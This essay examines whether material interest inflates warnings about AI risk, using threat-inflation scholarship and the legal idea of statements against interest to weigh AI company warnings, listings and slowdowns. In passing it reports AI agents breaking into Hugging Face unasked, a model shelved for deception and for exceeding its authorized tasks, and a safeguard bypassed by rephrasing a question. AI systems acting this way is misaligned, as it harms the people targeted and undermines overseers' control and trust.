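# AI safety advocates who argue against their own funders, and what this shows about interest and inflated warnings

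## Threat inflation, material interest and statements against interest

Some people who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe do so against the wishes, or at least the financial interest, of whoever pays them. Researchers have resigned from AI companies and accused their former employers. Employees have signed letters demanding a right to warn the public. Campaigns to pause or ban the development of the most capable AI systems have taken money from people who own shares in AI companies. These cases bear on an old suspicion that professional warnings serve whoever pays for them. Critics say that advocates exaggerate the danger because alarm is profitable. Defenders point to the people who gave up money or jobs to speak. The critics answer that such people may have gained something else, such as esteem, progress for a cause, or insurance against the failure of their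 other investments.

How much the cases prove depends on what exactly the advocates are suspected of, and on what a statement against the speaker's own interest can show. Scholars of war and terrorism have studied threat inflation for decades, and lawyers have studied statements against interest for much longer.

### Threat inflation

The political scientists Thrall and Cramer, who edited a volume of essays on American foreign policy after the invasion of Iraq, define threat inflation as an effort by elites to create concern about a threat beyond the scope and urgency "that disinterested analysis would justify". They were thinking mainly of presidents and their officials, but the definition works just as well without the restriction to elites.

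The standard here is an analysis by someone with no stake in the answer, rather than the speaker's own belief, so a sincere person can still inflate a threat. *Democratic Alarmism*, a paper in political theory, instead defines exaggeration as presenting a danger as graver, nearer or more probable than the leader believes it to be. For example, a leader might announce that a virus kills 5% of those infected while believing that the figure is about 1%. By that definition, someone who believes every word of their warning is hardly an alarmist, though the paper allows for leaders who deceive themselves about their motives. If an AI researcher gives up a fortune to warn of a danger, that may be good evidence of belief, but it leaves open whether a disinterested analysis supports the belief.

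The definition also does not mention motive. Whether a warning is inflated is a separate question from why someone issued it, and a well-paid advocate may be right.

Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, applied the concept to the American debate of 2002–03 over invading Iraq, and gave four signs that distinguish inflation from ordinary caution:

1. The claims go beyond what disinterested experts would credit as plausible.
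2. The speaker asserts the worst case on one question after another, although the questions have little to do with each other.
3. The speaker holds reassuring evidence to a stricter standard than alarming evidence.
4. The reasoning is circular, as when officials inferred Saddam Hussein's weapons from his hostile intentions and his intentions from the weapons.

Kaufmann found all four in the Bush administration's case for war. From September 2002, for instance, officials said that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes suited only to centrifuges for enriching uranium. Analysts at the CIA, the Department of Energy and the State Department had already concluded that the evidence did not support this. Outside experts and the International Atomic Energy Agency pointed out that Iraq had stopped using that alloy in centrifuges before 1991, that the tubes' coatings suited rockets, and that an order of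 120,000 tubes was implausibly large for enrichment but reasonable for artillery. The president and the secretary of state still repeated the claim in early 2003.

Kaufmann could be this confident because inspectors had gone to look. Nobody can inspect a future catastrophe, and experts on AI disagree widely about how likely one is, so the test of whether experts find a claim plausible is hard to apply to AI. Double standards and circular reasoning are easier to check, because they can be found in the argument itself.

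Kaufmann names five causes: the administration's success in reframing the issue, its control of intelligence, the authority of the presidency, the weakness of the press and the opposition, and the shock of 11 September 2001. None of these involves anyone's income. On Kaufmann's account, top officials in the best-known modern case of threat inflation exaggerated for the sake of a policy. They wanted to remove Hussein and picked the intelligence that supported doing so.

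Money is more prominent in the work of John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University. His *Six Rather Unusual Propositions about Terrorism* (2005) uses the phrase "terrorism industry" for the consultants and bureaucrats who deal in risk, most of the media and nearly all politicians. By his count, international terrorists had killed about as many Americans since the late 1960s as lightning had, even including the 2001 attacks. Yet he argues that a large and often well-funded body of experts would have lost its work if the country had stopped worrying. Mueller does not accuse them all of lying. He sees no reason to doubt that George W. Bush's concern was genuine, but notes that Bush's approval rating rose more in September 2001 than any earlier president's had.

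Mueller also noticed that people who give failed warnings suffer little for it. In 2004 members of the industry expected an attack at the Athens Olympics, at both party conventions and around the presidential election. When none came, some of them took a new tape from Osama bin Laden as a sign that the following months were especially dangerous. People who predict disaster can always say that their warning prevented it, while people who wrongly said that all was well have no such excuse. *Democratic Alarmism* quotes the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who observed that successful scaremongering looks afterwards like mere scaremongering. So the absence of a disaster cannot by itself show whether a warning was inflated or useful.

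### Interest among the other explanations

Thrall and Cramer compare four competing explanations of threat inflation: realism, domestic politics, psychology and constructivism. All except realism, which starts from the distribution of power among states, have an obvious counterpart among AI advocates.

Material interest, meaning a stake in money, shares, salary, grants or market position, belongs mostly under domestic politics, alongside ordinary electoral calculation. Psychology would lead people to inflate threats even if nobody paid them. *Democratic Alarmism* reports the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's finding that people who hear of a horrific but very improbable outcome tend to focus on the horror and ignore the improbability. Constructivists look to shared ideas and norms to explain threat inflation. Cramer, in *Militarized Patriotism* (2007), denies that either presidential power or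 public fear explains the Iraq debate. According to a Cato Institute essay's summary, she argues that norms of patriotism led Democrats to back a war they had doubts about. Krebs and Kaufmann also offered competing accounts of that debate in *Selling the Market Short?* (2005). Scholars who agree that a threat was inflated can evidently disagree for years about the reason, even with an unusually full public record.

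Mueller later offered an alternative to the interest account. In *Public opinion as a driver of the national security state*, Mueller (2023) argues that officials and elites respond to public fear more than they create it. The share of Americans who called terrorism the country's most important problem rose from zero on the day before the 2001 attacks to 46% on the day after, too fast for any industry to have caused the change. In 2021, about 40% still worried that they or a relative might become a victim, although officials and the media had long since toned down their warnings. In an earlier paper for the Cato Institute, he called the process "substantially bottom-up". If he is right, people who profit from alarm may be meeting a demand they did not create. However, the evidence comes from a public that had just watched some 3,000 people die, and no event on that scale has caused public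 worry about AI.

### The interest account as a chain

The interest account is the claim that material interest explains why people issue AI warnings, or why they exaggerate them. Call whoever funds an advocate, whether as employer, donor or investor, the payer. The account then needs three things to be true:

1. The payer gains from alarm.
2. The payer selects or rewards advocates who raise it.
3. The advocates' claims bend towards alarm.

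If all three hold, the public hears more alarm than a disinterested analysis would justify.

A chapter on American defence politics from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, gives the fullest account of such a mechanism. It uses the economics of interest groups to explain what the payer gains. A weapons programme greatly benefits a few contractors and congressional districts but costs each taxpayer very little, so hardly anyone else has reason to learn enough to object.

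Contractors, though, are "too obviously biased to make compelling Cassandras", so they rely on officers, politicians and experts whom they fund for most of the detailed talk of danger. Kaufmann's history includes a similar case, though one without a funder. A book by the analyst Kenneth Pollack persuaded many moderates and liberals who would not have trusted the same claims from the White House.

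The chapter gives three reasons why experts' assessments resemble those of the defence establishment. People who choose to study weapons are more inclined than others to believe in using them. Analysts who live on grants and contracts tend to answer the questions their sponsors ask. Analysts who hope for a government post avoid straying far from what both parties already say. The result is what the chapter calls "selective speech, not necessarily dishonesty", in which an analyst writes about how best to meet a threat without asking how large it is.

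Each of these links can fail. The payer gains nothing if alarm costs more than it brings in, for example because a frightened public demands rules that shrink the payer's market. The payer then has a reason to want the danger understated. The Cato Institute chapter mentions exporters who play down a foreign threat because the response to it would close their markets, and presidents who do so because they want to cut the military budget. Anyone who explains warnings by the payer's interest therefore needs to estimate the net effect of alarm on the payer, not just identify one way it could profit from alarm.

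Selection and reward do not work if the payer hires or gives for other reasons, or cannot punish an advocate who says the wrong thing. They also matter less when rival payers fund the other side. An air force that fears for its budget has a strong reason to correct the army's exaggerations. According to the same chapter, American debate about threats becomes more balanced when budgets are tight and such rivals have to compete for money.

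The hardest link in the argument to observe is whether material interest distorts what advocates say. It does not if they would have said the same thing unpaid, and its effect is weaker where the organisation exists to be accurate. For this reason, the chapter expects better assessments from the CIA than from the armed services' intelligence branches, though it lists several pressures that pull the CIA back towards the services' view.

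The chain is ambiguous at this point, and much of the dispute over AI warnings depends on that ambiguity. Suppose that out of a hundred researchers, twenty think a danger is grave and eighty think it is modest. A funder who gains from alarm hires fifteen of the twenty and five of the eighty, and pays for their travel, reports and press officers. Three quarters of the researchers the public hears are now alarmed, compared with one fifth of the field. The third link fails for every advocate, because none of them has changed an opinion or said anything insincere, but the public is still misled.

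So it is necessary to separate three claims of different strength, all of which people make under the name of interest.

The **universal version** is the claim that interest explains all the warnings. It is the boldest version and the easiest to refute, because one person who warns for some other reason disproves it. The Cato Institute chapter, despite its suspicion, rejects this claim and says that incentives create general tendencies but that people often resist them.

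In its **average version**, the claim is that interest raises the general level of alarm. Individual exceptions do not refute it, just as one healthy lifelong smoker does not refute the finding that smoking shortens lives. A comparison between equally knowledgeable people who differ in what they stand to gain would test it.

The **selection version** holds that sincere people exist, but that payers' interests determine which of them get funding and a hearing. Even conclusive proof that an advocate is sincere therefore does not explain why we are listening to him and not to a colleague. It would be hard to reconcile this version with a payer who knowingly keeps funding or amplifying people whose success would do the payer serious harm.

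### Statements against interest

The usual reply to the interest account appeals to the common-sense idea that people do not lie to hurt themselves. American courts have a rule based on this idea. They generally exclude hearsay, which the rules reprinted by Lewis & Clark Law School define as a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. They do so mainly because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. But Rule 804(b)(3) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* makes an exception if the speaker is unavailable to testify and a reasonable person would have made the statement only if they believed it to be true. The reason must be that it was "so contrary to the declarant's proprietary or pecuniary interest", or so likely to destroy a legal claim of theirs or expose them to civil or criminal liability.

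A report from the New Jersey Courts quotes the rationale of the federal drafters, who assumed that people do not make damaging statements about themselves unless they have good reason to think them true. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Williamson v. United States* (1994), reproduced on FindLaw, writing that "reasonable people, even reasonable people who are not especially honest", tend not to incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying. A large part of the argument's appeal is that it does not require the speaker to be a good person.

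The courts nevertheless apply the exception carefully, and their precautions fit the AI cases fairly well. In *Williamson* the justices read it narrowly, so that only remarks that themselves damage the speaker qualify, not everything else said along with them. If a suspect admits to driving the getaway car and adds that a friend planned the robbery, the admission harms him, but blaming the friend quite possibly helps him. Similarly, a researcher who gives up shares to criticise an employer may have lost money by making the criticism without losing any more by also forecasting the end of the world.

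When a party in a criminal case offers such a statement that exposes the speaker to criminal liability, the amended rule also requires corroborating circumstances that clearly indicate the statement is trustworthy. The judge has to consider everything that supports or undermines it. Even if the judge admits the statement, the jury can disbelieve it.

The rule on statements against interest covers only property, money, legal claims and liability, not the admiration of one's friends. So a speaker who loses a salary but gains a following has still spoken against interest under the rule.

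For AI warnings the notion has to be a little wider than the lawyers' one, since the person who speaks and the person who pays are often different people. A statement against interest is a statement that would cost the speaker or the payer something if others believed it or acted on it. The cost may fall on only one of the two. An employee with no shares and another job waiting can do an employer great harm at little personal expense, and a campaigner on a steady salary risks nothing by calling for a law that would ruin the donor. (Economists treat such acts under the broader heading of costly signals, acts that reveal a belief because those without the belief would find them too expensive.)

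The usual measure of the strength of such evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Suppose a mechanic earns money by replacing brakes. Of every 100 sets that are sound, he says that 80 are fine and talks the owners of the other 20 into repairs they do not need. Of every 100 that are worn, he wrongly passes 5 and says that the other 95 need replacing. He is therefore 80/5, or 16, times as likely to say "fine" if the brakes are sound as if they are worn. He is 95/20, or a little under 5, times as likely to say they need replacing if they are worn as if they are sound, so his statement is stronger evidence when it loses him work.

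Now suppose the garage is fully booked and he would rather not have the work. He passes every sound set, but also 40 of the 100 worn ones. The likelihood ratio for "fine" drops from 16 to 2.5, although the customer hears the same words and he turns down the same fee. His statement is weaker evidence because he now gains from avoiding the work, and she can't see that gain.

A likelihood ratio compares two particular hypotheses, so the same act can be strong evidence against one version of the interest account and almost none against another. If the universal version is true, a sincere warning that ruins the person who gives it should never occur, whereas the selection version allows for such warnings occasionally. Against the selection version, the ratio may therefore be close to 1, meaning that the warning favours neither side. Those who cite AI advocates against the interest account rely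 on three kinds of case: researchers who resign from AI companies and then warn about them, employees who sign open letters against their employers' policies, and halt campaigns (organised efforts to pause or ban the most capable systems) whose donors own shares in the companies that would have to stop.

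## The view that AI warnings profit the companies and their backers

People who hold the interest account about AI usually begin with the oddity that the companies selling the technology also warn about it. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaigning and research group AlgorithmWatch, contrasts these companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953 cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Other industries have copied them ever since. Even nuclear power companies, which had real disasters to explain, always played down the danger. AI executives, by contrast, say that their products might one day wipe out civilisation, and Kayser-Bril argues that they do so because it benefits them.

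Critics have suggested three ways that warnings about AI could benefit the companies that build it. The warnings could make a product look powerful, frighten governments into passing rules that hurt competitors, or draw attention to remote catastrophes and away from the harm AI is already doing. A company could easily gain in one of these ways while losing in another.

### Danger as advertising

The computer scientist Andrew Ng lists the incentives for alarm in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in The Batch, his education company's newsletter. He writes that some entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to attract investors, on the logic that anything that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. He adds that alarm is cheap publicity and lets a company offer its own product as the safe alternative. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering,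 Faculty Associate says* (2026), Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, dismisses the warnings as more "unsubstantiated claims of power". The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* (2026).

The argument works because a warning about AI usually contains two claims: that a system can do something remarkable, or soon will, and that this could end badly. An investor who believes the first claim but isn't worried by the second will think more highly of the company.

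*When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, shows how closely the two claims can go together. It warns that AI systems may become able to design and train their own successors (recursive self-improvement), and that people could then lose control of them. As evidence, it reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's products and systems, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company's newest model could make a small training program run about 52 times faster, whereas a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. All of these figures could appear in a sales brochure, but a brochure would probably omit the report's caveats that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity and that Claude still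 lags well behind people in choosing what to work on.

Anthropic had linked danger to sales more directly in April. It announced that a model called Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems and browsers, declined to release it to the public, and gave access to about 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Apple. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) treats this as part of a long effort to build a brand. It also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing", in which a company magnifies a risk and then sells the remedy. Altman has an interest in saying this because he runs Anthropic's main competitor, and he has also issued many warnings of his own.

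In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport treats the June report as the last straw. He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this as long as less cautious carmakers exist. He calls such warnings from AI companies "doom trolling". He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they must stop work at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

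The dilemma leaves out Anthropic's stated position, which is that the danger is real and that stopping alone would do little to reduce it. According to its June report, a pause by one company "accomplishes much less" than a joint one, because it would only change who is in front. This belief is convenient for a company that wants to carry on, but a person can hold it sincerely. One of Newport's readers replied that oil companies knew in the 1970s what their product might do to the world and kept selling it. So carrying on with a profitable business is weak evidence that a company doesn't believe in the danger. The oil companies also hid what they knew, presumably because they thought the truth would hurt sales. Anyone who argues that AI warnings are advertising has to explain why AI companies would expect them to help sales.

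On this view, even a resignation can help the company. An engineer who quits to say that the product is terrifying sounds more believable than a chief executive who calls it almost superhuman, because the engineer has nothing to sell. Arms contractors rely on outsiders for the same reason, according to the Cato Institute chapter. The danger the engineer describes also tends to lie in the future, so it gives customers no reason to cancel their subscriptions today.

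But people who resign usually also accuse the company of something. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he said that it was not acting responsibly. The company responded by pointing to its safeguards, and City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* presented the warning as a nuisance for its planned share listing. Claims that the technology is powerful may help to sell it, but an accusation of carelessness hurts a company that markets itself as careful. If that accusation also counts as good publicity, it is hard to name anything an employee could say that would be evidence against the view that warnings profit the companies.

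### Rules that burden rivals

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to favour the companies it is supposed to restrain. Ng writes that companies training large models have pushed governments to place heavy burdens on competitors, including those that publish their models for anyone to use. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former chief AI adviser, makes the same charge against Anthropic, and the French AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued similarly, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*. Ng and LeCun have sympathies of their own. Ng says he strongly favours open-source AI, and LeCun was for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, which gave away its models.

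Suppose a safety law costs every developer $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, and half of revenue for one that takes in $100 million. If the small company closes, the large one may gain more than it pays to comply. But if the law also delays products or puts customers off, the whole market shrinks. If it shrinks by a tenth, a company that had 40% of it needs more than 44% of what is left to keep the same revenue, before counting the cost of compliance.

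California's SB 1047 gave the companies a chance to act on such a calculation. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to adopt safety plans, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after the bill's author made many of them, told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. It later endorsed a narrower successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025.

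If the capture argument were right, the leading companies should have welcomed such a law, but three of them opposed it. OpenAI's opposition is particularly hard to reconcile with the argument, because Altman had signed a public statement in 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. A company that wanted to turn alarm into rules would hardly have opposed the first serious set of them. However, OpenAI's conduct does fit the suspicion that it issued warnings without intending to act on them. Ng mentions another possible beneficiary, businesses that help AI companies comply with regulation, and accuses a prominent backer of SB 1047 of that kind of conflict of interest.

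Anthropic's record is harder to interpret. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to stop American states from regulating AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him arguing in November 2026 that any federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from being sued. An established company that wanted the law to protect it would normally ask for a single national rule and a shield against lawsuits. But Amodei also backs three bills to tighten controls on chip exports, which would directly hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

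Amodei's proposal for a joint slowdown is the critics' strongest example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that coordination would give leading developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and acknowledges that some forms of it are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to do less. If the leading developers slowed down together, none would lose its place, each would save some of the cost of racing, and newcomers might find it harder to enter the market. The analyst Holger Mueller, whom Fudan University cites, asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition to protect its position. But a sincere plan would look much the same, since few companies would volunteer for a slowdown that ruined them.

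### Remote risks and present harms

Kayser-Bril is mainly concerned with distraction. Neither the American government in 2016 nor the European Commission in 2021 mentioned the collapse of society when writing about the risks of AI. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives signed a letter calling for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. At the time European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. By September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the industry leaders' words about extinction and, seconds later, praising the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. He thinks the executives probably noticed that the story worked and didn't need a secret meeting to arrange this.

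He also cites a precedent, saying that Musk promoted the hyperloop, a system of passenger capsules that existed only in theory, to stop plans for a high-speed railway in California.

The order of events fits the argument, but it cannot show what von der Leyen would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Unlike the Commission's 2021 draft, the AI Act that became law in 2024 also contains duties for the most capable general-purpose models. So even if alarm about the future weakened some rules, it probably helped to add others, which apply to the companies that supposedly benefited.

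The subject of the warnings matters too. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, told the news agency AFP that the real danger lies in the present, citing job losses, surveillance and the concentration of power. But Olson observes that by April 2026 Altman and his peers had largely moved from warning about extinction to warning that AI will destroy jobs. An executive who predicts mass unemployment is drawing attention to one of the harms Whittaker named.

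### Who ought to warn

Each argument implies a different pattern of warnings. If warning of AI's dangers advertises its power, everyone who sells AI has a reason to warn, and we should expect stronger warnings when a company needs money. If the warnings are meant to burden rivals, the leading companies should warn and support strict laws, while companies that are behind should resist both. If the warnings are meant to distract, executives should talk more about remote dangers and less about visible harms whenever lawmakers turn to present ones.

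In the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the heads of the largest technology companies mostly did not warn of AI's dangers. Only Elon Musk said outright that AI might threaten human existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, thought AI tools were much more likely to save people than to destroy them. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared the technology to a microwave oven. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg had urged Musk in 2014 to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

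This is enough to refute the idea that warnings about AI profit every company that sells it. A critic could still make the narrower claim that warnings profit young companies that depend on investors and have little else to show them. Altman's career fits that claim quite well. In February 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By September 2024 OpenAI was one of the best-known companies in the world, and he published an essay on the coming age of AI in which the only specific drawback he named was disruption to the labour market. He may have dropped the warnings because he no longer needed them, but he may also have changed his mind or begun to follow legal advice.

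The older statements are a poor guide to how executives talk now. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, and by the end of the weekend Altman, Musk, Nadella and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly backed him (Parekh 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Huang had dissented two days earlier. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

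Material interest can explain part of this line-up. Nvidia sells chips to everyone in the race and would lose orders if it slowed, whereas the companies that buy the chips might welcome a slowdown. But that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei gives this as one of his two reasons for writing, along with the speed at which AI was beginning to improve AI. People who were simply reacting to the news would also have changed their tone at about the same time.

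### Warnings and share listings in 2026

If companies use alarm to attract investors, they should do so most visibly when they first offer shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for a listing, and *When AI builds itself* came out three days later. OpenAI filed as well on 8 June, and the same day Altman and his chief scientist proposed an international body with the power to slow AI development. Anthropic then released Fable 5, the most capable model it had offered the public, and the next day Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding regulation.

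The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* sets out this sequence and offers two readings of it. The companies may believe what they say and want rules that bind their competitors too. Or they may have noticed that policy papers cost nothing and let a company say "we warned you" if something goes wrong.

The wording of the June report gives the second reading some support. Anthropic says that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing down, and that it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Few people think rivals will meet this condition soon. If there were a 1% chance that they did, and a pause would cost Anthropic $10 billion, the expected cost of the offer would be $100 million. The real figure would be lower still because the rivals would have paused too, so the offer is hardly a statement against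 interest.

The dates are weaker evidence than they seem. Anthropic was producing alarming material about once a month that spring. It announced Mythos in April, and in early May Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at about 60%. If warnings arrive at random at that rate, roughly one week in five will contain at least one. So even if the filing was certain to produce a warning within a week, a warning in that week would be only about five times as likely as it would be by chance. Anthropic had also closed a $65 billion funding round at a $965 billion valuation about a week before it filed. The June report cannot have affected that valuation, though years of earlier warnings might have.

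Critics of the listings also disagree about what the warnings were for. Gary Marcus, an academic known for attacking exaggerated claims about AI, told AFP that the talk of slowing down looked like "pre-IPO marketing", meant to soothe a public that had turned against AI. If so, the companies were trying to seem less frightening, which is the opposite of the motive alleged in the advertising argument.

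In the same weeks, executives were becoming more cheerful about jobs. According to 凤凰网's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal story, Altman told a conference in late May that the industry had been roughly right about the technology but badly wrong about its social and economic effects. Amodei had said in May 2025 that AI might eliminate half of all entry-level jobs, but a year later he was stressing that companies could do more with their existing staff. He wrote in June that he had issued the warning to give governments and businesses time to adapt, and that lasting job losses were still possible.

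Commentators quickly saw commercial motives in the executives' calmer tone. Il Post's *Ora le aziende di AI vogliono rassicurarci che andrà tutto bene* (2026) says in its summary that chief executives had realised apocalyptic forecasts no longer helped business. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026) cites the need for a good story before a listing as one of several reasons. The economist David Autor suggested that executives may have realised that saying their great new product will wreck the economy is bad strategy. These are outsiders' guesses. No investor seems to have said publicly that they asked for a calmer tone, and Altman explains his own change by saying his forecast was wrong.

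The employment figures had given executives a reason to reconsider. The consultancy EY-Parthenon found that the share of chief executives who expected investment in AI to cause large layoffs fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026. A study by the companies Ramp and Revelio Labs found that employment had grown about 10% faster at the heaviest users of AI than at similar firms that had not adopted it.

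The change still counts against the advertising argument. Executives dropped the warning that AI will do the work of half a company's junior staff, though that prediction is about the most direct advertisement they could show a business customer. The distraction argument fits the change better, because the companies said less about a harm people could already see and more about a remote one.

By early September, Anthropic and OpenAI differed in tone. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which might publish its prospectus within days, had loosened its safeguards so that they would interrupt 85% fewer medical and biological questions. OpenAI, which was further from a listing, was restricting the most dangerous abilities of its new Astra model and publishing an essay about AI systems that escape human control. Ten days later,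 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, although Fortune (2026) had just reported that Anthropic hoped to list as early as mid-October. His call counts against the conclusion a critic could have drawn from the earlier contrast, that companies sound less alarmed as they approach a listing.

### The government as an investor risk

Being seen as dangerous can also harm an AI company. On Friday 12 June, eleven days after its filing, Anthropic announced that it was taking Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 offline because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. The interruption lasted twenty days, by Parekh's count. Roytburg (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that investors now had to consider whether a valuation of nearly $1 trillion accounted for a government willing to shut off the company's flagship product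 overnight. The technology analyst David Linthicum told the magazine that anyone investing in these companies should have expected intervention.

This weakens the interest account's first assumption, that the payer gains from alarm. But it is unclear how much of the trouble came from Anthropic's warnings. The government had already blacklisted the company in March, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Media reports traced the June order to researchers at Amazon, who had gotten information about software vulnerabilities out of Fable by rephrasing a question.

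Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors, with about $8 billion already committed and up to $25 billion more to come. It also sells competing models, and the analyst Dion Hinchcliffe thought it would not suffer much if the leader stumbled. An investor with stakes in several competitors can evidently do serious damage to one of them without losing much itself.

A week after warning that humanity might lose control of AI, Anthropic called the flaw in its own product minor and said that rival models could reveal the same information. The interest account predicts roughly this combination of alarm about AI in general and calm about the model on sale. But an honest company might well say the same, because a model that reveals software flaws poses a very different danger from one that designs its own successors. Dozens of security executives signed a letter agreeing that the ability to reveal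 such flaws was a normal feature of any model built to write secure code.

### Delays and shelved models

A company gives up more by holding back a product than by publishing an essay. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after it did badly in tests of alignment, meaning whether a system pursues what its developers and users intend. The model was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do. These safety problems would also annoy paying customers, so a company unconcerned about catastrophe might have made the same decision. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

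Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, in what ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) calls the largest initial public offering on record. Eleven days later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and calls it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had already reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees, including several senior leaders, off the teams that build its models.

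Other people thought the delay was trivial. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the post a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. Anthropic gives up six weeks (42 days), so on this estimate the world gains only 5 to 7% of that time. One reason for the gap is that research can continue while a training run is on hold.

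Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable, and suggested that the law require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran these figures through the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a motorist driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

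These estimates measure how much the delay improves safety. The interest account depends on how much the delay harms Anthropic, which can be very different. If the company leads by three months, a six-week delay could erase half its lead even if it makes little difference to the rest of the world. Part of the delay also serves the company's own interests. Amodei says the delay's main purposes were to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who stole the weights would have Anthropic's most valuable asset.

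EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus had already mentioned a delay of this kind, and had warned that safety measures might slow the company down relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth. Such a warning protects the company, although it looks like a statement against interest made to the people whose money Anthropic wanted. Shareholders can sue over a risk that was left out of a prospectus, so companies fill the risk section with everything that could go wrong.

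### Share prices, sales and recruitment

Nobody seems to have published a study that isolates the effect of warnings on an AI company's valuation, sales or hiring. The evidence consists of a few share price movements and what the companies say about themselves.

The clearest fall in share prices followed Amodei's September essay. On the next trading day, SoftBank, one of OpenAI's biggest investors, fell 10%, the chipmaker SK Hynix more than 6%, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML more than 5% and Nvidia more than 3%, according to *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (Sunil, 2026). So a warning that other executives had endorsed apparently cost the industry's backers and suppliers a great deal of money. Anthropic's shares were not yet trading, so we cannot tell whether Amodei's company lost or gained. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, fell only slightly.

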